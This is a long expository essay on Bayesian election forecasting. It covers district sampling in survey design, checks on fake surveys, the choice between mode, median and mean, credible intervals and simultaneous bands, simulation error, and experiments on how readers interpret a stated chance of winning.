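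Covering more districts helped more than interviewing more people. With one survey of 1% of voters, Mitra and Dey raised the share of districts visited from 10% to 75%, and candidate results far from the true one became much less likely. When they instead held the share of districts at a quarter and raised the number of respondents from 0.1% to 10% of voters, there was no clear improvement in Himachal Pradesh, but a clearer one in Karnataka, where the first party had a larger lead.

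The error of the vote estimate explains most of this. If a party's share varies between districts with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, the value that corresponds to the cube rule, a survey that visits 17 of 68 districts has a standard error of about 2.8 points from the choice of districts alone. With 42,000 respondents, the choice of people adds an error of only about 0.2 points. The survey therefore estimates votes about as precisely as a simple random sample of 310 people from the whole state. Visiting 34 districts would reduce the error to 1.6 points, while interviewing ten times as many people in the same 17 would hardly change it.

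Mitra (2026), in *Dirichlet-Swing*, found the same pattern in simulated surveys of four Indian elections. For Gujarat in 2022, raising the share of districts visited from 10% to 50% increased the chance of an accurate seat projection from 19% to 53%. Interviewing ten times as many people in 10% of the districts increased it only to 22%.

The 2026 study tested another way to project seats. It uses respondents' previous votes to estimate how voters have moved between parties, then simulates every district from its last result. With 1% of voters and 10% of districts sampled, this raised the chance of an accurate projection for Gujarat from 16% to 33%. With half the districts sampled, it was worse than counting the visited districts (52% against 61%). The simulations assume that people report their previous vote correctly. Karandikar has found that Indian respondents consistently over-report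 voting for the last winner, even when that party is now losing, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

### The simple baseline and earlier work

Mitra and Dey compare their method with a simple Dirichlet model that doesn't require simulating elections. The model treats votes as KOALA does. It treats seats the same way, using a second Dirichlet prior to which the analyst adds the number of visited districts where each party leads.

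This baseline treats votes and seats as independent, so it can give a high density to impossible combinations. In the example with 25 voters, B has 10 supporters and needs three to win a district, so it can win at most three districts. The baseline would still allow B four or five seats if a survey found it ahead in most of the districts visited.

The vote part also has far more weight than the seat part. Five surveys of Tripura provide 120,000 respondents but only 75 district results, so a candidate with the right votes can rank highly whatever its seats are. The third party has no seats in eight of the baseline's ten best candidates for Tripura, and one or two in the other two. Mitra and Dey tried rescaling the counts to balance the two parts, but many candidates then gave the second or third party far too many votes or seats.

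Mitra and Dey's simulation avoids impossible combinations, because every seat count comes from a complete election with the right number of votes. But the baseline also treats 120,000 people from a few districts as a simple random sample of the state, which makes the vote posterior far too narrow. They don't report a more demanding comparison, which would correct the effective sample size and then convert draws of the vote shares into seats using uniform swing.

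Mitra and Dey explain the lack of comparisons by saying that no known method has the same aim, and they call their work the first probabilistic model for analysing surveys of district-based elections. They overlook several earlier studies. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues had already produced a posterior for seats in Spain by weighting simulated elections, which is close to Mitra and Dey's method, although not for single-member districts. Karandikar's win probabilities had been used for Indian elections for years. Cerina and Duch (2021), in *Polling India via regression and post-stratification of non-probability online samples*, forecast India's 2019 election from online surveys.

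None of these three studies treats a survey's own count of leading parties as data with a separate likelihood, and none models the random choice of districts in the same way.

### Checking a survey after the election

Once the result x is known, the analyst can use the same simulations to estimate how probable a published survey y would have been if the company had sampled fairly. Mitra and Dey divide this probability, P(y | x), by P(y), its average over the elections that the prior allows. A ratio above 1 means that the survey is more probable given the actual result than on average, which they regard as support for the survey.

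They tested this with 100 genuine surveys, 100 fake ones and 100 malicious ones. Genuine surveys sample the actual election, fake surveys sample an invented election, and malicious surveys mix a genuine result with one in which everybody votes for the same party. The table gives the average ratios.

| | Genuine | Fake | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripura | 10.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Himachal Pradesh | 17.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
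| Gujarat | 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Karnataka | 30.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Genuine surveys have the highest average in every state, but a limit of 1 is much too lenient. The average malicious survey passes in all four states, and the average fake one passes in three. In Gujarat, the genuine and malicious averages are close.

Mitra and Dey's second measure divides P(y | x) by its value for the most probable survey. It separates the two groups better, averaging 0.41 for genuine surveys and 0.0012 for malicious ones in Himachal Pradesh. But genuine surveys average only 0.07 in Tripura, because the election models can't reproduce the result there. Ordinary bias, such as that from a wrong guess about turnout, could also produce a low value, because the survey model leaves it out. Neither measure can therefore distinguish an honest survey with a bias of a few points from a dishonest one.

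## Reporting one result: mode, median and mean

A headline usually has room for only one number per party, so the analyst has to choose one to summarise the posterior. The posterior mode is the result with the highest probability or, for a continuous vote share, the highest density. The median has half of the posterior probability on each side, and the mean is the average over all draws.

The mode, median and mean are the same if the posterior is symmetric and has a single peak. The posteriors for large parties' vote shares are close to this, so the choice hardly matters for them. In the Forsa posterior of 2013, for example, the Union's mode and mean are both 39.9%. The summaries differ for small parties and for seats.

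### What a wrong number costs

Decision theory bases the choice on a loss function L(a, θ), the cost of reporting a when the truth is θ. The analyst reports the value of a with the lowest average loss over the posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the standard results:

- The mode is best if only an exact hit counts and all misses are equally bad.
- The median is best if the loss is the absolute error, |a − θ|.
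- The mean is best if the loss is the squared error, (a − θ)².

The median minimizes the average absolute error. Raising the reported number by one seat reduces the error by one seat in every draw above the old number and increases it by one in every other draw, so this lowers the average error as long as more than half the draws are above the old number. The average squared error equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the reported number and the mean, so reporting the mean minimizes it.

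Suppose that a party near an electoral threshold has a 45% chance of winning no seats and a 9.2% chance of winning each number of seats from 31 to 36. The mode is 0. The median is 31, because the probability of 31 seats or fewer is 54%. The mean is 0.55 × 33.5, or 18.4.

| Reported number | Chance of an exact hit | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mode) | 45% | 18.4 | 619 |
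| 31 (median) | 9% | 15.3 | 437 |
| 18.4 (mean) | 0% | 16.6 | 279 |

Someone who bets on the exact number of seats should choose the mode, 0, and a newspaper that expects readers to judge it by how many seats it was off should print the median, 31. The mean is a number of seats that the party cannot win, but it is still useful for sums, because a coalition's mean number of seats is always the total of its parties' means.

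The mode of 0 is misleading in another way, since the party will probably enter parliament. Its 55% chance of doing so is split among six possible seat counts, each far less likely than 0. The mode would stay at 0 until the chance of missing the threshold fell below one in seven. The median, by contrast, can jump after a small change in the probabilities. If the chance of no seats rose from 45% to 51%, the median would drop from 31 to 0, while the mean would fall only to 16.4. For a posterior like this one, or the two-peaked German ones, it is better to give two figures: a 55% chance of entering parliament, and 33 or 34 seats if the party does.

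An overestimate can also be better or worse than an underestimate of the same size. *The Bayesian Way* notes that absolute-error loss extends easily to this case, and the best number to report is then a percentile other than the median. If the party is renting offices for its members, and having one too few costs three times as much as having one too many, it should plan for the 75th percentile, which is 34 seats.

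### The same posterior on two scales

The mode also depends on the scale used to measure support. Suppose 3 of 100 respondents support a small party and the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), the two-party version of KOALA's. The posterior is Beta(3.5, 97.5), with a mode of (3.5 − 1)/(101 − 2) = 2.5%, a median of about 3.2% and a mean of 3.5/101 = 3.5%.

Many of the models described earlier work with the logit, or log-odds, instead of the share θ. A density is probability per unit of the scale, and a tenth of a percentage point covers more of the log-odds scale at 2.5% (0.040) than at 3.5% (0.029). Switching scales therefore spreads the probability more thinly at the lower end and moves the peak upwards. In the formula, the density is multiplied by θ(1 − θ), which makes it proportional to

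θ^3.5 × (1 − θ)^97.5

and this has its peak at 3.5/101, or 3.5%. The table converts each log-odds summary back into a share.

| | Calculated on shares | Calculated on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Median | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Mean | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Converting the draws from log-odds to shares keeps them in the same order, so an analyst gets the same median by taking it before or after the conversion. The mean generally differs because the conversion is not linear. An analyst can always convert the draws to shares before averaging them, and shares are probably the scale most readers care about.

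*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) reports critics' argument that the mode's dependence on scale disqualifies it as a Bayesian estimate, and proposes a version that does not depend on scale. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) gives a formula for one such version, which divides the posterior density by the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well the data can distinguish neighbouring values of θ. For a simple poll, this means multiplying by √(θ(1 − θ)). The small party's mode is then 3.0% on either scale, the same as its share in the poll. However, this adds a technical convention that few newspaper readers could interpret.

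The usual argument for reporting the mode of a continuous share also has a gap. The probability of reporting such a share exactly right is zero, so the argument relies on counting any report within a small distance of the truth as a hit and letting that distance shrink to zero. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) shows that this does not always lead to the mode. It does for a smooth curve with one peak, such as the Beta posterior here, but in practice the best report still depends on the distance allowed. For the small party, it is 2.6% if a hit means within half a point of the truth and 3.0% if it means within 2 points.

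These differences shrink as the sample grows, but even a tiny one can matter near a threshold. In the Forsa posterior, the FDP's mean of 5.02% is above the 5% threshold for entering parliament, but its mode of 4.97% is below it.

### One party at a time or all together

With several parties, the joint mode is the most probable complete result, while a single-party mode is one party's most probable result, whatever the others get. *The Bayesian Way* points out that the two can differ. In this invented parliament of 100 seats, only three results are possible.

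| | Probability | Party A | Party B | Party C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 40% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Result 2 | 30% | 47 | 45 | 8 | 100 |
| Result 3 | 30% | 45 | 47 | 8 | 100 |
| Single-party modes | | 50 | 50 | 8 | 108 |
| Single-party medians | | 47 | 47 | 8 | 102 |
| Means | | 47.6 | 47.6 | 4.8 | 100 |

The joint mode is result 1, in which party C wins no seats, although C has a 60% chance of winning 8. The single-party modes add up to 108 seats because they combine the large parties' best case with C's. The medians add up to 102, and only the means are certain to add up to 100.

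Vote shares have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the Forsa posterior, which has eight categories, the single-party modes add up to 99.7% and the medians to 99.9%. With a poll of only 100 people and the same categories and prior, the modes would add up to 94%.

The simplest fix is to rescale the numbers. Multiplying the medians by 100/102 and rounding gives 46, 46 and 8 seats. These add up to 100, but they don't match any of the three possible results, and the figures for A and B are no longer their medians. Rescaling the modes and rounding gives 46, 46 and 7, which is still one seat short. Rescaling is harmless for vote shares that miss 100% by a few tenths of a point, but with seats it can produce a parliament that is impossible under the electoral law.

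Another fix is to publish one representative draw. The analyst measures the distance between two draws by adding up the differences in each party's seats, then picks the draw with the smallest average distance to all the others. With 10,000 draws there are about 50 million pairs, which a computer can easily compare. In the example, results 2 and 3 each have an average distance of 7.6 seats, against 9.6 for the joint mode. The seats in a representative draw always add up to the right total and comply with the law. But results 2 and 3 are equally good choices here and put different parties first, so publishing either would suggest that one party is more likely to lead when neither is.

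For vote shares, the means are probably the most practical choice, since they add up to 100% without adjustment. For seats, a representative draw better illustrates a possible parliament, while the medians are better for a table of individual parties, with a note that they may not add up to the total number of seats.

### The most frequent outcomes of 2024

The most likely result can still be improbable when there are many alternatives. For the 2024 American presidential election, Silver's *The 128 paths to the White House* reports how often each combination of winners in the seven main swing states came up in 70,000 simulations in late September. Seven states with two candidates allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The most frequent one occurred 15,273 times, or 22%, and the rarest only twice.

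If the states had been independent coin tosses, each combination would have had a probability of 0.8%. The most frequent one was much more common than that because Silver's model, like *The Economist*'s, correlates the errors of different states. It still appeared in only 22% of the simulations.

The share falls further when the outcome is an exact number of electoral votes. When Joe Biden was still the candidate, Silver (2024), in *The presidential election isn't a toss-up*, reported that a Biden win with exactly 270 electoral votes was among the most likely individual results, with a probability of 3 to 4%.

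Silver's final run also shows that the most frequent outcome and the more likely winner can differ. Kamala Harris won 40,012 of the 80,000 simulations, Donald Trump won 39,718 and 270 were ties, the newspaper Dawn reported. After the election, Silver wrote that the most common scenario had been a Trump sweep of all seven swing states, at 20%, followed by a Harris sweep at 14%. Harris made up the difference in simulations where the swing states split, which gave her wins in about 36% of all simulations and Trump wins in about 30%.

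Trump swept the swing states and finished with 312 electoral votes, the most common total in Silver's simulations, at 6%. That is much lower than the 20% for a sweep because in simulations where Trump was strong enough to win all seven states, he often won others too, such as New Mexico or Minnesota. The exact match alone is weak evidence that the model was good, because its predicted probability was so low.

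Other forecasters used different summaries:

- Wang (2024), in *A final snapshot and House prediction*, took the median of all 72 quadrillion combinations of state and district results, which very slightly favoured Trump. He named a modal outcome only for a scenario in which he shifted the polls 1.5 points towards Harris. It gave her 292 electoral votes.
- Split Ticket's *Our Final Forecast* (2024) gave Harris a 53% chance and projected exactly 270 electoral votes for her. For the House of Representatives, it had Democrats favoured in 214 seats, Republicans in 209 and 12 toss-ups. Picking a winner in each toss-up produced a Democratic majority of 219 to 216.
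- *My election model for the 2024 United States presidential election* (2024), a personal blog post, gave Trump a 44.6% chance and published all three summaries. The mean was 262.6 electoral votes, the median 264 and the mode 270. The mean and median fall short of the 270 needed to win, and the mode just reaches it.
- 270toWin's *2024 Presidential Simulation*, which ran 25,000 simulations every morning, told its visitors that "No individual result is particularly likely to happen".

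Split Ticket's House total counts the most likely winner of each seat, so it is a sum of single-race modes. It may not be the most likely total, for the same reason that the modes in the invented parliament added up to 108. It also counts every narrow lead as a certain win, as in the earlier example of ten districts. The toss-ups of 2024 split 5 to 7, so the distortion was probably small.

A map of favourites is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Morris (2024), in *538's final forecasts for the 2024 election*, expected the favourite to lose in 14 of the 66 House districts that the model rated competitive, and in three of the districts that it rated solid. The favourites in the 66 competitive districts therefore had an average 79% chance of winning. If the districts were independent, the probability that all 66 favourites would win would be at most (52/66)⁶⁶, or about one in 7 million.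 Shared errors would change that figure, but a map without upsets would still be very unlikely. For the House as a whole, Morris reported the median, a one-seat Democratic majority.

### Finding the mode from draws

To find the median, the analyst sorts the draws and takes the middle one. The mode takes more work and is usually less stable.

For seats, the mode is harder to estimate from simulation draws than the median, because the obvious method, counting how often each number occurs, is sensitive to chance. Suppose a party's seats follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.6 seats. The central number then has a probability of 6.04%, and the number two seats higher has 5.77%. In 10,000 draws, they should come up about 604 and 577 times, but chance typically moves the difference between the counts by about 34. The number two seats higher therefore has a one in five chance of coming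 up more often than the central one, and several other nearby numbers are just as close in probability. The median of the same draws has a simulation error of less than 0.1 seats.

The estimate of the mode improves slowly with more draws, because outcomes near the top of a bell curve have almost the same probability. Counting draws works much better when one outcome is clearly more likely than the rest. Trump's total of 312 electoral votes was a large spike in Silver's simulations, because every simulation in which he won all seven swing states, with no surprises elsewhere, gave that total.

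Exact vote shares almost never repeat across draws, so the analyst can't find the mode by counting. The analyst can instead smooth the draws, for instance by replacing each one with a small bell curve and adding the curves up. The mode then depends on how wide the curves are. In the earlier example with a 45% chance of no seats, curves with a standard deviation of 2 seats leave the mode at 0. Widening them to 3 seats merges the curves for 31 to 36 seats into one hump, and the mode becomes its peak, between 33 and 34. Smoothing also puts some probability on negative numbers of seats.

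The third method is optimisation, in which a program starts from one set of parameter values and keeps moving to values with higher posterior density until it can find none. It is fast because it needs no draws. But if the posterior has several peaks, the program may stop at a lower one, as *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* warns. A search over a short list of candidates, like Mitra and Dey's in Tripura, can miss the highest peak.

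In a large model, optimisation finds the joint mode of all the parameters, including house effects and every day's support. The election result in that joint mode is not necessarily the most likely one. Applying the electoral law to the joint mode is no more reliable than applying it to the average vote shares.

The median is usually stable, but a small change in the draws can move it across a gap in the distribution if the cumulative probability there is close to 50%, as it is between 0 and 31 seats. Of the three summaries, only the mean cannot jump in this way.

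### What forecasters published for the 2026 midterms

Forecasters of the 2026 American midterm elections mostly led with the chance that a party would control each chamber. In August, Morris (2026), in *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic*, gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026), published on election day, put those chances at 99% and 67%. Silver and McKown-Dawson (2026), in *FLIPR 2026 midterm election forecast*, gave odds for every Senate, House and governor's race.

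Forecasters who gave a number of seats used a median or an average. Solid Purple's *2026 Midterm Election Forecast* (2026) reported a median of 227 Democratic House seats in late August, with an 80% range. Silver's October forecast had an average of 52 Democratic Senate seats, according to Whaley's *The 3-Point Problem in Nate Silver's 16 October Senate Midterms Forecast* (2026). Silver gave the party a 74.6% chance of a majority, but Whaley calculated that a 3-point shift in the polls towards Republicans would leave it with exactly 50 seats.

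Solid Purple's median forecast for the Senate was 50 seats for each party. That split would give Republicans control because the vice president, a Republican, breaks ties. Solid Purple gave Republicans a 56% chance of control. Ebanks, Katz and King, in *ElectIt*, a forecast of all House and Senate seats, warn readers not to bet on point estimates, or evaluate them, without their uncertainty estimates.

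## Reporting uncertainty: credible intervals, regions and event probabilities

A credible interval shows how far off a party's estimate might be, which a single number does not. It is a range that contains a stated proportion of the posterior probability, such as 95%. Many ranges fit that definition, so the analyst also needs a rule for choosing one.

An equal-tailed interval leaves out the same probability on each side. For a 95% interval, the analyst sorts the draws and cuts off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. A 95% highest-density region contains the values with the highest posterior density that together hold 95% of the probability, and no other region with the same probability is smaller. Lecture slides from the University of South Carolina illustrate this with a horizontal line across the posterior curve, where the region is all the values for which the curve lies above the line.

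The two rules give the same range when the posterior is symmetric with one peak. They differ for the small party with 3 supporters among 100 respondents, whose posterior is Beta(3.5, 97.5). The table gives 95% ranges, converted back into shares where necessary.

| | Calculated on shares | Calculated on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed interval | 0.9% to 7.8% | 0.9% to 7.8% |
| Highest-density region | 0.5% to 7.0% | 1.0% to 8.4% |

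The ends of an equal-tailed interval are percentiles. According to lecture notes from Duke University, a value stays at the same percentile after any conversion that keeps the values in order. A highest-density region changes with the scale, for the same reason that the mode does. However, the equal-tailed interval here includes a share of 7.5% but leaves out 0.6%, where the density is almost twice as high.

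### Credible and confidence intervals

Jackman forms his 95% intervals from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of 25,000 draws. He uses the classical term "confidence intervals" for them, but they are equal-tailed credible intervals. For confidence intervals, the 95% is the share that would contain the true value if the survey were repeated many times. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value in this election, given the prior and the likelihood. Over many elections, 95% of credible intervals will contain the result if results vary according to the prior and polling errors follow the likelihood.

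With a flat prior and a large sample, credible and confidence intervals are nearly identical, but an informative prior can make them differ. If the polls average 52% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval is 47.1% to 56.9%. Adding the earlier prior, with a mean of 48% and a standard deviation of 4 points, gives a 95% credible interval of 46.7% to 55.0%. Neither interval accounts for a bias that the analyst has left out of the model.

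### No seats, or more than thirty

The choice of rule matters most when the posterior has a gap. The party in the earlier example had a 45% chance of winning no seats and a 9.2% chance of each total from 31 to 36. Its equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0 to 36, which holds 100% of the probability but includes 30 seat totals, out of 37, that the party cannot win. The highest-density region contains 0 and five of the six totals from 31 to 36, and holds 91%.

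The region holds 91% rather than 90% because seats are whole numbers. It is not unique, since any five of the six numbers would do. *Smallest covering regions and highest density regions for discrete distributions* (2022) settles some ties by choosing the most probable of the smallest sets, but here every choice of five has the same probability. With real draws, simulation noise would decide which number drops out. Stating the chance of entering parliament separately, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem.

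When a posterior has two overlapping peaks, the probability level also matters. In the 2013 Forsa example, the seat share of the Union and the FDP had peaks near 47.0% and 50.2%, each with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the peaks are equally high, the equal-tailed 50% interval runs from one peak to the other, 47.0% to 50.2%, and includes the dip between them. The 50% highest-density region splits in two, covering about 46.4% to 48.0% and 49.2% to 50.8%. At the 95% level, both rules give a single range from about 45.0% to 52.2%, so a report with only 95% intervals would hide the two peaks.

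### Several parties at once

Stoetzer and colleagues published intervals for seven shares in the 2017 German election, those of six parties and "others". If seven 95% intervals were independent, the probability that all of them contain the result would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

Party shares are not independent, because they add up to 100%. With only two parties, the 95% intervals either both contain the result or both miss it, so the probability that both contain it is still 95%. With seven shares, the probability that all the intervals contain the result can be anywhere from 65%, if no two intervals ever miss together, to 95%, if all seven always miss together. For a normal posterior, it is at least 70%, the value for independent intervals.

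The Bonferroni correction guarantees a joint level of at least 95% for the seven intervals, whatever the dependence between them. It divides the permitted 5% probability of a miss equally, so each interval gets a level of 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.3%. The guarantee holds because the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. With normal posteriors, each interval extends 2.69 standard deviations on either side of the mean instead of 1.96, which makes it 37% wider. For k independent intervals, *Coverage of Credible Sets for Regression under Variable Selection* (2024) gives the exact level for each as the joint level to the power 1/k, which here is 0.95^(1/7), also 99.3%.

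An analyst can also build the intervals from the draws, which takes the actual dependence into account:

1. Calculate the posterior mean and standard deviation for each party.
2. In each draw, find the party that is furthest from its mean, measured in its own standard deviations, and record that distance.
3. Find the number c that 95% of the recorded distances do not exceed.
4. Give each party the interval from c standard deviations below its mean to c above it.

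By construction, 95% of the draws lie inside all seven intervals at once. If the shares are weakly correlated, c is close to the Bonferroni value of 2.69.

Even these wider intervals allow combinations of shares that don't add up to 100%. The lower ends of the seven intervals that Stoetzer and colleagues published add up to 82%, and the upper ends to 118%. To avoid this, the analyst can rank the draws by their joint posterior density and keep the top 95%. These draws approximate the joint highest-density region, and the shares in each draw add up to 100%. But such a region doesn't fit into a table with one row per party.

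If only a few complete seat results are possible, a report can list them. In the invented parliament, parties A and B each win 45 to 50 seats and C wins 0 to 8. Those ranges allow 324 combinations of whole numbers, but only three are possible results.

### A whole campaign

The same problem arises across days, rather than parties, in a chart of support over time. Jackman labels the shaded bands in his charts "pointwise". Each of the 114 daily intervals has a 95% probability of containing support that day, but the probability that the whole path stays inside the band is lower. *Calculating probabilistic excursion sets and related quantities using excursions* (2016) warns that pointwise bands have no joint interpretation.

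If the 114 days were independent, the probability that every daily 95% interval contains the true level of support would be 0.3%. Support on neighbouring days is similar, so the actual probability is much higher, but it is hard to guess. In simulations with smooth curves, *Bayesian Simultaneous Credible Bands for Polynomial Regression* (2026) found that pointwise 95% bands contained the entire curve about 81% of the time for quadratic curves and 75% to 77% for cubic ones. A random walk can change direction on any day, so the probability for it is probably lower.

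Applying Bonferroni to 114 days would widen each interval to 3.5 standard deviations on either side. Jackman's intervals for the second-last week, which were at most 3.5 points wide, would grow to as much as 6.3 points. This is wider than necessary because the correction does not account for the similarity between days. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) notes the same drawback when comparing Bonferroni bands with bands based on the largest deviation.

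The method using draws also works for days. The R package in *dsp* (2026) uses one multiplier for all days and chooses it so that the band contains the entire path in 95% of the draws. It ignores days on which the estimate doesn't vary, such as election day in Jackman's model, where he fixed support at the official result. This band is symmetric around the mean, so it could fall below zero for a very small party. The *excursions* method avoids this by building the band from percentiles and moving them outwards until the band contains the whole path often enough.

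Pointwise intervals are fine for a date chosen in advance, such as election day. A simultaneous band is safer for a claim that comes from scanning the chart, such as "the party was ahead at some point in September". For example, *A Semiparametric Bayesian Generalized Linear Mixed Model with a Nonparametric Count Distribution* (2026), which studies epileptic seizures, counts two curves in its simulations as different in shape only if the simultaneous band excludes zero on at least one day.

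The analyst can also answer such questions directly from the draws. To estimate when support peaked, the analyst finds the day with the highest support in each draw and counts how often each date comes up.

### Which level to choose

Published forecasts use different probability levels for their intervals. Linzer reported 90% intervals. Yang, Cai and colleagues report in *Swaying the Public* that FiveThirtyEight published the 10th and 90th percentiles in 2022, which gives an 80% interval. Stoetzer and colleagues chose 5/6 because it is the chance of not rolling a six with a fair die, which they consider easy for a general audience to understand.

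The table shows what each level means for a party at 52% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, assuming a normal posterior.

| Level | Interval | Misses if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.3% to 53.7% | 1 in 2 |
| 80% | 48.8% to 55.2% | 1 in 5 |
| 5/6 | 48.5% to 55.5% | 1 in 6 |
| 90% | 47.9% to 56.1% | 1 in 10 |
| 95% | 47.1% to 56.9% | 1 in 20 |

The width of a 95% interval depends on how often very large polling errors occur, which is the part of the model for which past elections provide the least evidence. If the posterior instead follows a heavier-tailed t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same 50% interval, the 95% interval widens from ±4.9 to ±6.3 points. Intervals at lower levels are less sensitive to the tails. They are also easier to check, because results should fall outside them more often.

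A low credible level can mislead readers who treat the ends of the interval as limits. In the table, the 50% interval contains no losing result, although the party has a 21% chance of being behind. Showing two levels is a good compromise. Stoetzer and colleagues drew the 95% interval in light grey and the 5/6 interval in dark grey on the same chart.

### Simulation error

Intervals and probabilities from draws also carry simulation error. Bauer and colleagues found a majority for the Union and the FDP in 2,633 of 10,000 draws. The standard error of that fraction is

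√(0.263 × 0.737 / 10,000) = 0.4 percentage points

so reporting 26% is reasonable, while 26.33% would suggest precision that the simulation doesn't have. Stoetzer and colleagues had 3,000 draws and gave the AfD a 43% chance of becoming the third-largest group in parliament. The simulation error there is about 0.9 points, or somewhat more if successive draws are similar. If an event never occurs in 10,000 draws, its probability under the model could still be as high as about 0.03%.

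Simulation error is easy to reduce with more draws, and it is usually much smaller than the error from a wrong model. KOALA estimated a 0.4% chance of a Union and FDP majority in 2017. More draws would make that estimate more precise, but allowing for a shared bias of 2.5 points raised it to about 17%.

### The case for event probabilities

Bauer and colleagues want the media to shift their attention from party shares to the probabilities of events. They write that before the 2017 election, the media often described a coalition as "losing" its majority merely because its joint share had dropped below 50% from one poll to the next. Sampling error alone can easily cause such a drop. The probability of a majority accounts for both this error and the chance that a small party misses the threshold. It also answers readers' usual question of who will be able to govern.

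Event probabilities can make small differences in votes look very large. An FDP share of 4% in a Forsa poll corresponded to almost no chance of entering parliament, and a share of 6% to near certainty. In January 2017 the AfD led the Left and the Greens by 3.9 points, and its KOALA probability of being the third-largest party was 100%. By June it was 1.9 points behind the Left, and the probability was 1.2%. Shortly before the election it was 1.7 points ahead, and the probability was 96.8%.

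Stoetzer and colleagues put the chance of the same event at 43% two days before the election. Their forecast had the AfD only 0.6 points ahead of the FDP and the Left, which partly explains the lower probability. They had also found that their model was overconfident about past elections, so they added an error term based on how far earlier polls had missed, whereas KOALA allows only for sampling error and rounding. The AfD did finish third, but that one result is compatible with both probabilities. Reporting event probabilities alone is a serious problem because a reader who sees only 97% or 43% can't tell what kinds of error the number includes.

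Bauer and colleagues propose showing the probability beside a density plot of the simulated shares, with the area where the event occurs coloured. A row of such plots shows how the distribution changes over the campaign. The plots show much of what the probability alone leaves out, such as how close the likely results are to a majority and whether the distribution has two peaks. They also plot probabilities on an axis that stretches the range around 50% and compresses the ends. This keeps readers from making too much of a move from 95% to 99%, but it also plays down a rise from 1% to 5%, even though the event becomes five times as likely.

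A probability can sound more decisive than an interval even when both come from the same posterior. In *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), Gelman considers a candidate at 52% with a standard error of 2 points. The usual margin of error is 4 points, so a newspaper might call the race a statistical tie. The same numbers give the candidate an 84% chance of winning the most votes.

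### How readers understand a chance of winning

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested the two formats on 4,151 members of a Pew survey panel. Each respondent read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared their views. Respondents were randomly assigned to see A's projected vote share (45% to 55%), A's probability of winning (13% to 87%) or both. They then estimated A's vote share and chance of winning, and rated how certain they were about who would win. The table shows the average answers for the strongest forecast.

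| What respondents saw | Their estimate of A's vote share | Their estimate of A's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. Across all the forecasts, they were also 7 points more certain about the winner, on a 0-100 scale, than those who saw the vote share. Some confused the probability with the vote share. Of those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both numbers.

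Half of the respondents who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points, but the margin had no effect on their estimates or their certainty. This suggests that printing an interval may not be enough to convey uncertainty, although the experiment tested only one way of presenting it.

The two formats were not equivalent, however. A share of 55% with a 95% margin of 2 points implies a chance of winning above 99.9%. At the same share, an 87% chance requires a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The mismatch arises because the paper's formulas divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of surveys for the margin but not for the probability. The larger uncertainty is more realistic for a Senate race, given how much bias Senate polls have in common. The mismatch doesn't affect the finding that people who see 87% expect a landslide, but makes it harder to judge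 which group's estimate of the chance was more accurate.

In a second experiment, 1,171 participants played five rounds of a game in which they belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for their own. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a probability of winning, both drawn at random. A probability 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share.

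That null result is weaker than it sounds. Per point of distance from 50%, the estimated effect was 0.17 points for the probability and 0.13 for the vote share, but the vote-share estimate was very imprecise because the shares varied only between 40% and 60%. Probabilities also vary more than vote shares in real forecasts, so they could still have the larger effect. But a game with small stakes and no campaign is a poor basis for estimating turnout in a real election. In the first experiment, where respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, about 93% said they would vote, whichever format they saw.

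### The dispute and later studies

Silver responded that the paper should not have been published, because its respondents were underconfident rather than overconfident. Gelman found no evidence for this in the paper. The table above contains some, since people who saw an 87% chance estimated it at only 70% on average. But the same people overestimated the vote share by almost 10 points, so there is some evidence for both sides.

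Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen independently reached a similar result in *High Chances and Close Margins*, where people took a stated chance as a stronger sign of victory than a statistically equivalent margin. In one study of 1,163 people, those who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, compared with 52.6% in the forecast. The effect also appears outside politics. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* reports that participants bet more on basketball games when they saw a chance of winning instead of a point spread.

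Urminsky nevertheless rejected the conclusion that probabilities depress turnout. Four of the studies asked 854 people about their voting intentions, and the format had no significant effect (p = 0.13). He also argued that the distortion is smallest in close races, where lost votes would matter most. The *Projecting Confidence* team replied that stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, and that an effect appeared once voting had a cost. Gelman considered the null result too noisy to be conclusive and said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election, which still seems the right conclusion from these experiments.

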